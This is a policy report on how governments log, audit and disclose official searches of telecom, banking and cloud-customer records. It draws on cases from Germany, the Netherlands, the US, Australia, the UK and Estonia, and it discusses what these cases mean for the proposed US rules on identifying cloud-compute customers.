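Since the companies can't see the searches, the regulator's log is the main record of them outside the police. It must include the time of each search, the search terms, the data returned, the person and agency asking, and the agency's case number. It doesn't have to include the facts behind the search, so an auditor would also need the police file. Data protection authorities can inspect the log, but the regulator must delete each entry after a year. The regulator checks whether a request is lawful only if it has a particular reason to. If a police officer looked up a former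 partner's new number and nobody suspected it within a year, the best independent evidence of the search would have been deleted.

Germany has had a similar system for bank accounts since 2003. Each bank keeps a file of its accounts that lists the names and birth dates of account holders and other authorized users, and the names of beneficial owners. The financial regulator, BaFin, searches these files for police and prosecutors, and the Federal Central Tax Office searches them for tax offices and some benefit offices. A search shows which accounts a person has but not the balances or payments. Officials must request those from the bank separately. Banks can't see these searches either, although BaFin has to log its own. Tax offices generally have to tell the account holder afterward, which gives the person a chance to complain.

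The German Constitutional Court has ruled twice on access to phone subscribers' data. In January 2012 it upheld the automated look-up. The court accepted that each search intrudes on a person's right to control their own data, but considered the intrusion modest because a name and address reveal little by themselves. It was stricter about the older method, in which police write to a company and an employee replies. It ruled that the existing law did not let police use this method to find out who had been using a temporary internet address, because the company would have to examine records of its customers' connections, which the constitution protects more strongly. The court also struck down a rule that gave police access to passwords and PINs even where police had no right to use them.

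Parliament rewrote the law in 2013, and in May 2020 the court struck down much of the new version. It held that officials generally need a specific danger or an initial suspicion of a crime before asking for subscriber data. It set a stricter standard for requests involving internet addresses and required officials to record the legal and factual grounds for each one. The court let the rules it had struck down stay in force until the end of 2021 at the latest, to give Parliament time to replace them.

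Each of these cases took about seven years, and both were about whether the laws were too broad. The judges did not examine a sample of searches to see how officials had used their powers. Their rulings changed what officials may ask for but provide almost no evidence about how often officials break the rules.

### Yearly audits in the Netherlands

Dutch police and intelligence services search phone and internet customers' details through the justice ministry's Central Information Point for Telecommunications Investigation (CIOT). Companies send it an updated customer file every day and do not see the individual searches. Unlike Germany, the Netherlands requires an annual audit of these searches, and the justice minister reports on it to parliament.

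The audits are not fully independent. The government's central audit service reviews the smaller investigative agencies, but the police audit themselves, according to ADR's *Onderzoek Centraal Informatiepunt Onderzoek Telecommunicatie (CIOT) bij opsporingsdienst OD-NLA 2025* (2025). Even when it reviewed a smaller agency, the service asked about the agency's internal checks of its searches and user accounts.

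The audits go back to at least 2007. In October 2011 the justice ministry sent parliament the results of a quick check of six users of the system. The covering letter, the Directoraat-generaal Politie's *Bevindingen quick scan bij zes gebruikers CIOT* (2011), promised updated rules, a reminder to police managers to follow them, and an outside inspection the next year. The ministry's inspectorate, the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, found a lack of uniformity across the country in that inspection.

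Police auditors later reported better results. *Rapportage CIOT*, by the police audit department Concernaudit, concluded that the police met the rules and agreements on many points in their 2018 searches. But Concernaudit's *Rapportage CIOT 2024* (2025) said that urgent searches outside office hours and the consistent recording of procedures were still concerns. It advised the police to update their written procedure and make sure that staff followed it, especially for those urgent searches.

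Night and weekend searches are a plausible weak point for any system that requires a second person's approval, because that person may be at home. The Dutch audits have been good at finding such gaps in procedure. The gaps seem to be fixed more slowly, since the police were still working on consistent procedures more than a decade after the inspectorate noticed the lack of uniformity. The audits also reveal little about deliberate misuse, which an officer could conceal by completing the form correctly.

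### The US database of bank reports

In the United States, banks send reports on their customers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A bank does not know who later reads its reports, and it is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported them for suspicious activity.

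Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the reports with FinCEN's own tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches in it that year. Some federal agencies also have what FinCEN calls integrated access, meaning they receive a complete copy of the data and load it into their own systems. They ran 61.38 million searches in those systems, or 96 percent of the total.

There are too many of these searches to review them all by hand, the way the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed the FBI's U.S. person queries. At one minute per search, reviewing a year's 63.9 million searches would take more than 500 people working full time for a year. Many of the searches are probably automatic checks of long lists of names, so auditors might do better to examine the rules that trigger those checks and then sample the other searches.

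The copies also make FinCEN dependent on other agencies. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that 11 agencies had copies in 2019 and had given about 35,000 people access to them, compared with about 14,000 outside users of FinCEN's own tool. (The Bank Secrecy Act, or BSA, requires the reports.) In 2005, FinCEN had begun signing agreements to provide copies. Its policy was to review at least every five years whether each agency still needed its copy, but auditors found no evidence that it had ever done so.

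FinCEN did not always know which agencies had copies of its data. One of its lists showed 13 agencies and another showed 14. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, had a copy for more than ten years without a written agreement on how to protect it. FinCEN cut off that access in 2022. It accepted all the auditors' recommendations, and says it has renewed more than 70 percent of its agreements and will reassess access to copies every five years.

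An earlier report in the same series, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024), found that FinCEN could not produce any documents showing that agencies had told it when they closed an employee's user account for improper searches, as they are supposed to do. FinCEN staff said the rule was hard to enforce. If a police department closed a detective's account for looking up a neighbor's finances, FinCEN might never learn of it. FinCEN has since put deadlines for these notices into its agreements.

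These administrative failures do not show that officials widely misused the data, but they do mean that FinCEN was in a poor position to know whether officials had. The inspector general started this work in June 2019 and has left the most relevant question, how FinCEN monitors people's use of the data, for a fourth and final report. That report was still pending when the third came out in February 2026.

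One known case of misuse came to light much faster. On May 4, 2018, John Fry, an analyst in the IRS's criminal investigation division, downloaded five suspicious activity reports connected with Michael Cohen, President Trump's former personal lawyer. Details became public within days, and the Treasury began looking for the source. Investigators used access records to identify Fry, according to JURIST's *Federal prosecutors charge IRS agent with leaking Michael Cohen's banking records* (2019). Prosecutors filed a complaint on February 4, 2019, nine months after the download. Fry pleaded guilty that August and was sentenced in January 2020, according to TIGTA's *IRS Employee Sentenced for the Unauthorized Disclosure of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2020), a notice from the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration.

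The log worked well once investigators knew from the public leak which reports to ask about. If Fry had read the reports out of curiosity and told nobody, the same entries would probably have gone unnoticed among millions of others.

FinCEN also runs a program in which it asks banks to search their records instead of searching its own. An investigator who meets the legal standard of credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering can have FinCEN send a suspect's name to thousands of banks, which report any matching accounts. The banks therefore see every name. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organizations, and banks reported 64,259 matches. This program serves a narrower purpose than the database, so the much smaller number of requests does not by itself show that officials search the database too freely, but it does show how much easier searching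 becomes once the government has its own copy of the records.

### The US database of company owners

Of these systems, FinCEN's newer database of company owners is the most similar to records of cloud computing customers. It defines an owner in almost the same way as the proposed US rule for cloud providers, and it has better safeguards than the database of bank reports. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), the system logs the date of each search, the user, the reason and whether the user was searching on somebody else's behalf.

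Since May 2025, FinCEN staff have checked a monthly sample of these searches for weak reasons, search terms that don't fit the stated reason, and people who search unusually often. FinCEN says it had found no problems by March 2026. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because only six law enforcement agencies had access, three of them later left, and the number of searches had been low since October 2024.

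FinCEN must also audit each agency with access every year. By December 2025 it had sent questionnaires to four of them and received three replies, but it could not say when it would finish. It also had no written rules on which kinds of violation would lead it to revoke an agency's access. Officials told GAO that they preferred to decide case by case during the trial period, and by March 2026 they were drafting rules. Deciding case by case makes sense for a handful of agencies, but it would be hard to do consistently for hundreds.

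The database also holds far more than the law now requires. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting their owners, which left out about 99 percent of the companies previously covered. A year later, the database still held about 16.4 million reports, and foreign companies had filed only about 15,000 of them. All 16.4 million remained searchable while FinCEN worked on a final rule. Even a perfectly kept query log would not reveal this problem, because each search could be proper under rules that let officials see records the government no longer has a reason to collect.

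### Police requests for phone data in Australia

Australian police usually don't need a warrant for phone customers' records. A designated officer in the same agency authorizes the request, and the phone company supplies the data. The company sees each request but can't easily check whether the officer had the power to approve it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, inspects the police records afterward.

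These inspections regularly find violations. iTnews' *Australian police, regulators continue unlawfully accessing metadata* reports that the Ombudsman inspected ten agencies in the year to June 2019 and, at every inspection, found data that the agency had obtained without proper authority.

The worst known case involves ACT Policing, the part of the Australian Federal Police that serves Canberra and the surrounding territory. Its officers asked phone companies for "pings," which show where a phone is. The Canberra Times' *ACT police may have illegally accessed telecommunications data* reports that they followed the proper procedure in only nine of more than 1,700 requests from 2015 to 2019. Some of the problems dated back to 2007.

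The federal police identified the violations in January 2020, commissioned an independent audit and reported themselves to the Ombudsman, according to ACT Policing's *AFP management of telecommunication requests*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2021) blamed weak internal procedures and "a cavalier approach" to using the powers. The police accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

The Ombudsman's inspectors had been checking such records since late 2015, but the police uncovered the problem. The failures included record-keeping and reporting, so the inspectors may never have received the paperwork for many of the pings. The phone companies had received every request, and comparing their lists with the police's might have revealed the gap years earlier.

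The police may have had good reason to locate many of the phones outside the nine in 1,700, and those requests might have passed if the right officer had considered them. ACT Policing's *Statement regarding unauthorised telecommunications data access in 2015* describes an earlier case in which an officer approved 116 requests in two weeks without the power to do so, because of an administrative mistake seven months before. But when approvals and records are missing on this scale, an inspector can't tell which requests were careless and which were unjustified.

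### Error reports in the United Kingdom

British police need approval from outside their force for most requests for communications data, which includes who owns a phone number or was using an internet address. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes a separate body that grants or refuses these requests. That body merged into the commissioner's office, which oversees these powers, in March 2024. Once a request is approved, the phone company answers it, often through an automated system.

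The British system is unusual in how it treats mistakes. An agency must tell the commissioner within ten working days of establishing that it has made a reportable error, and an inspector then investigates. In 2017 IPCO counted 926 errors. If an error has caused someone significant harm and disclosure is in the public interest, the commissioner must tell that person, who can then go to a special tribunal. The commissioner decided eight such cases in 2018.

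Inspectors pay particular attention to software faults that cause phone companies to release many people's data by mistake, and to cases in which police act on wrong information. For example, detectives who want to know who was using an internet address at 9 p.m. London time might copy the time from a New York server log without converting it. The company could then identify whoever was using the address at a different time, and officers might search an innocent family's home. In 2023 inspectors investigated 11 possible serious errors across all the powers they oversee and confirmed two, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*. One was a wrongful arrest and the other concerned the seizure of migrants' phones.

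The ten-day deadline is strict, but it starts only when the agency has established the error. The rule works best for mistakes with visible results, since someone wrongly arrested will usually complain. An officer who invents a reason to look up a rival gets accurate records, causes no visible harm and has no reason to report the search. Approval by an outsider makes such searches harder, but the outsider still has to rely largely on the application.

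### The exigent letters affair

Between 2002 and 2006, the FBI obtained thousands of phone records without the legal orders it needed, even though phone-company employees saw every request. In early 2002, during the investigation of the September 11 attacks, a phone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office so agents could get records quickly. At first the analyst asked for a subpoena before each search. From November 2002 the analyst also accepted "exigent letters," in which the FBI claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow.

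The practice soon spread to FBI headquarters in Washington, where employees of three phone companies worked alongside the Communications Analysis Unit and could search their companies' databases. From March 2003 to November 2006, the unit issued at least 722 exigent letters for more than 2,000 phone numbers. In most letters, the unit claimed that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas, which was usually false. Many of the investigations involved no emergency.

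The proper way to get the records was a national security letter, a written demand that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. FBI policy required a supervisor, a field office lawyer and two senior managers to approve each letter, whereas no supervisor or lawyer had to review an exigent letter.

Agents often asked for records without even an exigent letter. They made these requests by email, in person or on sticky notes, for records of at least 3,500 phone numbers. They also asked for "sneak peeks," in which a company employee checked the database and described what was there, or let an agent look at the screen. A senior FBI official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room." One employee estimated having answered about 300 sneak-peek requests, nearly half of all the requests the employee received.

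Phone-company staff could have stopped the FBI's use of exigent letters, and one employee tried. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), the employee refused the first exigent letter in September 2004. A supervisor said to accept the letters but make sure that the legal orders followed. The employee then kept a spreadsheet of overdue orders and pressed the FBI for them. An analyst at another company told investigators that "it wasn't my place to police the police."

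In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, Fine (2010) put much of the blame on the office that FBI staff shared with phone-company employees. FBI staff regarded these employees as part of their team, and employees of all three companies sometimes wrote the exigent letters for agents to sign. The companies also worked under contract to the FBI, which probably made them less likely to refuse its requests.

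In two investigations of leaks to the press, the FBI obtained reporters' phone records or details of their calls without the required approval from the Attorney General. It loaded one set into a database, where the records stayed for more than three years until the inspector general's team discovered how the FBI had obtained them. FBI employees also gave the surveillance court incorrect accounts of the source of some phone data. The inspector general found five such misstatements in a limited check of 37 applications.

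FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004. They tried to limit the practice but did not stop it, and some of their advice was wrong. In 2006 FBI officials signed 11 national security letters to cover records the bureau already had, although the law did not allow retroactive orders. The FBI gave up exigent letters only after the inspector general reported on them in March 2007, in a review that Congress had ordered. By then more than four years had passed since the first letter in New York. The FBI later deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the numbers listed in the exigent letters and the 11 retroactive ones, and prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

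### How the problems came to light

| System | Can the company see the search? | What exposed the problem | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| German phone look-up and subscriber requests | Not in the automated look-up | Lawsuits against the laws | About seven years per case |
| Dutch look-up point | No | Yearly audits | Uneven procedures reported in 2012 and again for 2024 |
| FinCEN: leaked bank reports | No | Publication, then access records | Nine months until charges |
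| FinCEN: data copy without an agreement | No | Inspector general's audit | More than ten years |
| ACT Policing's pings | Yes | The police reported themselves | Up to 13 years |
| British communications data | Yes | Agencies report their own errors | Ten working days after establishing an error |
| Exigent letters | Yes | Inspector general's review | More than four years |

The times are only roughly comparable, because some run from the start of a practice and others from a single act. A system with many known problems may also just have better auditors. Still, the two longest delays, in Canberra and at FinCEN, both involved a missing authorization or agreement that nobody was routinely checking for. Discovery was quickest when the harm was visible, as with a leak or a wrongful arrest. An official who uses the information quietly is much less likely to be discovered in either way.

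Letting phone companies see the searches did not prevent misuse. In Canberra, the companies could not tell that the approvals were defective. In Washington, their employees could see that the legal orders were missing, but they mostly trusted the agents they worked beside. A company is a more useful check if its staff work in their own offices, can recognize a valid demand and have their employer's support when they refuse an invalid one.

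The company's records helped investigators even where its staff did not object. The FBI had no reliable system for tracking its informal requests, but one phone-company employee in Washington had kept a log and marked many of the searches "no paper." The inspector general could also subpoena the companies for documents. Investigators could not get such records from the phone company for a German or Dutch look-up, because the company never knew about it. In Germany they could use the regulator's log instead, but only for a year, and almost every problem in the table took longer than that to come out.

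## Transparency reports and notice to customers

One phone-company employee's log helped the inspector general reconstruct the exigent letters affair, but customers and the public could not see it. In a transparency report, a provider publishes a small part of what such a log contains, namely how many demands it received and how often it handed over data. When a provider gives notice, it tells a customer about a particular demand. A provider can report or give notice of only the searches it knows about.

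### How a provider counts demands

Suppose a federal investigator wants to know who pays for Larkfield Trading's computing. The investigator sends the cloud operator a subpoena, probably through a website. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, Google has an online system where verified agencies submit requests, track them and download the answers.

The operator's staff check that the demand is valid and classify it by legal type. Oracle (2026), for example, distinguishes search warrants, grand jury subpoenas, requests to preserve data, and administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues without prior approval from a judge. The type limits what the investigator can get. According to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, Microsoft requires a warrant or its local equivalent for content, such as emails and files, but only a subpoena for other data. Most compute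 customer records are not content.

When a government demands customers' records, the cloud provider's staff count the accounts affected, answer or refuse the demand, and record whether they gave the government any data. Most large providers publish the totals every six months.

The totals depend on a company's counting rules. If a subpoena names two Larkfield accounts and a later warrant names one of them again, Google counts two requests and three accounts. It also counts an account that turns out not to exist, but it can leave out accounts that a request describes by criteria instead of identifying. A demand for every customer that rented more than a thousand chips and paid in cryptocurrency might therefore add one request and no accounts, even if it exposed hundreds of customers.

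A high share of requests that lead to disclosure doesn't mean that Google gave officials everything they asked for. Google counts a demand as one where it produced data even if it refused most of the demand and handed over a single sign-in record.

### Business customers and consumers

Most demands concern consumer accounts. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests for consumer data and 190 for enterprise customers' data. The enterprise figure was up from 168 in the first half. Microsoft had to provide data in 94 of the 190 enterprise cases. It disclosed content in 45 of those 94 and only other data, such as subscriber details and network addresses, in 49.

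None of the enterprise disclosures involved content stored in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which is reassuring for a company worried about its code or model weights. However, Microsoft does not give a separate figure for Azure account records, so some of the 49 could have revealed who an Azure customer was and when it signed in.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publicizes a similar figure. According to its *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, AWS had not given the US government any enterprise or government customers' content stored outside the United States from 2020, when it began reporting the figure, to June 2025. The claim does not cover content stored in the United States, demands from other governments, or account records. AWS also publishes the number of demands it receives. GRC World Forums reported 523 for the second half of 2020, 390 of them from the United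 States, but these figures are too old to indicate the current level.

Google also reports government requests about enterprise cloud customers separately. In the first period it reported this way, the second half of 2019, 282 of 81,785 requests (0.3 percent) concerned these customers, according to Google Cloud. Google's *Global requests for user information* shows that the total for all users had risen to 236,520 requests about 510,794 accounts in the first half of 2024.

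The AI companies report fewer requests, but the numbers are growing fast. OpenAI received 57 requests for non-content data in the second half of 2024, 224 in the second half of 2025, and 620 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025 and 22 for the second half, plus seven requests to preserve data. Neither company separates business customers from consumers in these counts.

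| Provider and period | Customers counted | Requests | Some data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | Consumers | 27,412 | 66% |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | Enterprise | 190 | 49% |
| Google, January–June 2024 | All | 236,520 | 82% |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | All | 309 | 68% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | All | 22 | 41% |

These figures exclude US national-security demands. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows combine requests for content, requests for other data and emergency requests.

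The word "enterprise" also has no standard meaning. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* counts a Google Cloud customer as enterprise only if Google bills it by offline invoice. A start-up that rents AI chips on a credit card would appear in the general total, along with Gmail users. Microsoft's main report counts anyone with an Azure subscription as an enterprise customer, but its one-page enterprise summary mentions only customers with more than 50 "seats," or user licenses, so a ten-person AI laboratory might fit one definition and not the other.

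Large providers try to redirect investigators to the business customer. AWS cites 2017 Justice Department guidance that advises prosecutors to ask the business customer for data before asking its cloud provider. This works well when the suspect is one employee of a large firm. But an investigator who suspects that Larkfield itself is hiding a Chinese owner can't ask Larkfield without warning it. In that kind of inquiry, officials will want the provider to hand over its records without telling the customer.

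### Reporting bands for national-security demands

US law restricts what providers can publish about FISA orders and the FBI's national security letters. Until 2014 they could publish almost nothing about FISA orders. After Microsoft and other companies sued, the government agreed to let them publish the numbers in ranges, and Congress put the arrangement into law in 2015 (50 U.S.C. § 1874).

A provider can choose among several formats. They trade detail against the width of the range, or band, and against delay.

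| Band width | What the provider counts | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Letters, content orders and non-content orders separately, every six months | Six months for FISA orders | Microsoft: 0–499 content orders affecting 33,500–33,999 accounts, January–June 2025 |
| 250 | All national-security demands combined, every six months | None after the period ends | OpenAI: 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts, July–December 2025 |
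| 100 | All national-security demands combined, every year | One year | Anthropic: 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts, 2024 |

Another format uses bands of 1,000 and gives more legal detail. In the two formats that separate the types of demand, a provider must wait 540 days before including the first FISA order for a new product or service. If a cloud company launched a new AI computing service today and received its first order tomorrow, the order could not appear in those formats until mid-2028.

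The number of orders reveals little about how much data a company hands over, because a single Section 702 directive can cover many targets. If Microsoft received fewer than 500 content orders covering at least 33,500 accounts, as its figures indicate, each order covered at least 67 accounts on average.

In 2014 Twitter challenged the restrictions, suing for permission to publish exact figures for the second half of 2013. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, ruled for the government in March 2023 in Twitter v. Garland. The judges agreed that the restrictions limited speech because of its content and so had to pass the strictest constitutional test. They held that the restrictions passed, relying partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

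The government's main argument was that exact figures would help foreign adversaries work out which services it was watching. A spy could compare companies' reports and move to the company with the fewest orders. This is a good reason to withhold recent figures, but it is less convincing for figures that were almost ten years old by the time of the ruling. A long series of exact counts could still show how the government's capabilities had changed, however.

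### A provider with five large customers

A hypothetical company rents AI chips to five very large customers, each with 40 user accounts. It reports receiving 0–499 FISA content orders affecting 0–499 accounts.

The company would report the same two bands whether the government had demanded nothing or had served a separate order for every customer and taken the content of every account. The second case would total five orders and 200 accounts. To leave the first band, the company would need to receive 500 orders in six months, or 100 per customer. A reader who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the company had received any order should still think so after reading the report.

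Readers can learn much more about Microsoft from a band of the same width. Its range of 33,500–33,999 accounts is accurate to within about 1.5 percent, so readers can use it to follow changes from one period to the next.

A company's decision to report national-security requests as a band, such as 0–249, is only weak evidence that it has received any. Amazon reported that band in 2015, and Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told SecurityWeek that it had "almost certainly" received at least one request. He presumably reasoned that a company with nothing to keep secret could just report zero. But a cautious company might publish a band every year as a matter of policy, so that its wording doesn't change when it receives its first order.

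Exact counts would fix this problem but create a worse one, because at a provider with few customers they could alert the target of an order. Suppose the chip company reported zero orders for three periods in a row and then one. Four of its five customers had been there throughout, and the fifth, Larkfield, opened its account just before the last period began. Larkfield knows that it has lied about its owner, so it would reasonably conclude that the order was about Larkfield, and it could delete its files and move to another provider. Even an exact zero would help Larkfield, by suggesting that the provider had not yet received such an order. At a company with millions of customers, a change from 212 orders to 213 would not alert anyone.

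Combining providers' figures would protect investigations better than using a wide band. If the government published one exact total for 20 cloud companies with 400 large customers among them, and that total rose from 30 orders to 37, the public would learn something about the trend but Larkfield would learn almost nothing. Publishing each company's exact figures after, say, five years would also help. Section 1874 already lets the government and a provider agree on a different form of publication, so these changes might not need a new law.

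### What the government publishes

The government can count things that providers can't see. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the thirteenth in the series, covers 2025. It gives totals for FISA orders, surveillance targets, national security letters and searches for Americans' information, and explains how the agencies count each one.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports 7,413 U.S. person queries by the FBI. It also reports that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 7,724 U.S. person terms to search the content of Section 702 data, slightly fewer than in 2024. The FBI's searches for material that prosecutors must give to defendants rose from 113 to 1,081. ODNI explains that this number depends on how many court cases require such searches, which can vary widely from year to year.

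Some totals change because of a single event. At other agencies' request, the NSA revealed 24,487 American identities that it had hidden in its intelligence reports, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI traces the rise to one report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Many of these identities may therefore belong to possible victims, but a reader who saw only the total could think that the NSA was exposing nearly twice as many suspects.

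ODNI says the FBI's queries "increased slightly," but they rose by 34 percent. Its summary also lists 113 searches for defendants' material in 2024, but says staff opened the results of 114. Either the two figures were calculated differently or one of them is wrong. ODNI says it sometimes has to revise earlier figures.

RISAA also requires the FBI to produce its own annual query report. According to the government's fact sheet *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, the report must include the number of U.S. person queries and statistics on why staff ran them. The FBI must also give Congress some figures every quarter.

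The reasons for the searches are the most useful addition. Another fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), classifies 3,934 of the searches in 2025 as about targets or subjects and 786 as about victims. The other 2,693 searches, or 36 percent, are in neither category. These could be searches for people in contact with a suspect, for example, but the totals don't show whether they are.

Providers' reports and the government's reports cannot replace each other. If an agency serves one demand on Larkfield's cloud provider and then searches the resulting records 200 times over the next five years, the provider can report only the demand. The agency could count the searches, but Larkfield's provider could not learn from the published totals for Section 702 which of its customers officials had searched for, or even whether they had searched for any.

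The 200 searches might not appear in any public total. The FBI's published count covers only searches for U.S. persons in Section 702 data, and Larkfield is a Singapore company whose records came from an ordinary demand. The U.S. government publishes no national total of subpoenas and warrants for stored customer records, so nobody can check the providers' combined figures against an official one.

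A drop in the number of demands a provider reports may be misleading. If an agency begins to receive customer lists with license applications, it has less need to send demands. Providers' reports would then show fewer demands while officials searched more customers' records than before.

### Telling the customer

Notice informs the person with the strongest reason to object to a demand. Unless the law forbids notice, AWS promises in its *Data Privacy FAQs* to give customers reasonable notice before disclosing their content, so that they can ask a court to stop or narrow the demand. Microsoft makes similar promises to consumers and businesses. For consumers, it makes exceptions in emergencies and when notice would defeat its own purpose, such as when a hacker controls the account.

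The timing of notice matters as much as the promise to give it. Notice after disclosure is a much weaker protection, because the customer can complain but can't keep the records private. Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, describes two people whose data US immigration authorities sought in 2025. Momodou Taal received advance notice and challenged the subpoenas, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) withdrew them. Taal's colleague Thomas-Johnson heard from Google only after it had given his account data to the Department of Homeland Security. This is only one pair of cases, and it comes from a company with a product to sell.

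Secrecy orders forbid a provider from notifying a customer. Under US criminal procedure, a judge can issue one if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation. The law sets no maximum duration, and an order without an end date can delay notice forever. When an order expires, the provider may give the customer delayed notice, and Microsoft says it does so unless an exceptional circumstance remains.

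National-security demands restrict notice even more. The FBI can impose secrecy on a national security letter without asking a judge, by certifying that disclosure could cause certain kinds of harm. It must later review whether the secrecy is still necessary, and the recipient can demand that a court review it. Companies that receive FISA orders may never tell the customer.

Providers can challenge secrecy orders, but judges often side with the investigators. In January 2023, prosecutors obtained a warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account and an order forbidding Twitter to tell him. Twitter objected that the order violated its right to free speech and delayed handing over the data. The trial judge fined it $350,000 for missing the deadline, and a federal appeals court upheld the secrecy order and the fine. A smaller cloud company might hesitate to take a similar risk for one customer.

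Many demands arrive without a secrecy order, and then the company's own choices matter most. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, explains that ICE subpoenas usually become public only when a user receives notice and goes to court or when a company describes them in a transparency report, so the list is probably an undercount. In *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back on ICE Subpoenas*, Trujillo urges companies to announce that they will not comply with unlawful subpoenas without a court order. A company that resists in private may protect its own user, but other users and companies can't learn from what it did.

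### Estonia's record of official look-ups

If a provider never sees a query, only the government can notify the customer. Estonia does this for some of its databases through the Data Tracker, a service on its state website since 2017. Residents sign in with their digital identity and see which institutions have looked up their data, when and for what purpose. The service generally names the institution and not the official, although patients can see which health workers have opened their medical records.

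Someone reading their own list knows things that an auditor doesn't. For example, an auditor may find nothing odd about a police station looking up a woman's address, but she may know that she has never dealt with that station and that her former husband works there. She can ask the institution to explain, or complain to the data protection authority.

The service covers only databases whose operators have connected to it, and the authorities can hide lookups that would reveal an investigation. It also relies on the agencies' own logs, so it would not show a search that the software never recorded. Probably few people check their list often. But an official tempted to look up a neighbor can't know whether that neighbor does, and the hospital trial described earlier suggests that staff behave better when they know someone is watching. There is little direct evidence on how much the Estonian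 service itself deters misuse.

Hiding searches made for investigations keeps cloud customers from seeing most of the searches they would care about. A system for compute customer records could disclose these searches after a delay. For example, a customer such as Larkfield could learn that an export-control office had opened its customer file two years earlier, unless a judge had extended the secrecy.

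### Whether publication has changed official behavior

The clearest change in government practice concerns secrecy orders. In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department and disclosed that it had received 2,576 of these orders in 18 months, of which 1,752 had no end date. In October 2017 the department told prosecutors to give specific reasons for each order and generally to limit it to a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit. The published figures made the problem easy to understand, but the lawsuit probably did more to change the policy, because the department risked losing.

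The new policy also did not make secrecy rare. ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year* reports that Microsoft later told Congress it had received up to 3,500 secret demands a year over five years. The 2016 figure works out to about 1,700 a year. The two counts may use different definitions, but they show no sign of a fall. The policy may have shortened secrecy orders without reducing their number.

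Publishing totals has not visibly discouraged government requests. The number of requests Google reported rose from 12,539 in the second half of 2009 to 236,520 in the first half of 2024, almost 19 times as many. Google also gained users over those years, and more evidence of crime moved online, so officials might have made more requests still without the reports. The share of requests for which Google produced some data fell from 76 percent in late 2010 to 60 percent in late 2016, then rose to 82 percent. Officials may have learned to write better requests, or Google may have become less willing to refuse them, and the totals don't show which.

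The FBI's record is also ambiguous. The government first published the number of the FBI's U.S. person queries in April 2022, and the millions it reported for 2021 became a major argument for reform in Congress. But the number had begun to fall in summer 2021, so publication can't have started the decline. Publication may have helped bring about RISAA's approval and audit rules two years later.

A short description of a few cases can be more useful than a large total. *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026) describes Reddit's report for the first half of 2026, which disclosed that the company had pushed back on four grand jury subpoenas about content related to ICE because the users appeared to be exercising their right to free speech. A table of subpoenas would not have singled out those four. Because Reddit said what they were about, reporters,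 lawmakers and other companies could ask whether prosecutors were using their powers against critics. A cloud provider could do the same without naming anyone, for instance by reporting how many demands sought the owners of a business account and how many sought every customer that matched a pattern.

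## Applying the safeguards to compute customer records

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would limit who at a cloud provider may read customers' records, but it sets no similar limits on the Department's own officials. The best-known research proposals also focus on providers. The Department or Congress would therefore have to add most of the safeguards for government searches of these records.

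### What the rules and research proposals leave out

The Department of Commerce could, under its proposal, demand a provider's written identification program within ten days, assess the provider at any time, and request an audit. The proposal's sections on record-keeping and audits do not require the Department to log which officials read a customer's records, to approve their searches, or to audit those searches afterward.

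The Department defines an identification program to include how a provider will "notify its customers about the disclosure of identifying information." But in the section on what a program must contain, the Department doesn't explain when to notify them. A provider could reasonably wonder whether to do so before each disclosure, afterward, or only in the sign-up terms.

Another term could make providers a weaker check on officials. A provider with a good program against abuse could ask for an exemption from the identification rules, and one factor in the decision would be "voluntary cooperation with law enforcement." The Department limits this to cooperation that other laws allow, but a provider hoping for an exemption would still have a reason to grant informal requests. The FBI got thousands of phone records through such requests in the exigent letters affair.

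The export rules of 2026 also focus on companies. In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent lab to test the chips and bars the lab from having a financial interest in anyone involved in the sale. The bureau sets no comparable condition for the officials who read the customer lists that come with the applications. In its summary of the November rule, the bureau describes checks by data centers, chip foundries and exporters, but no controls on its own searches.

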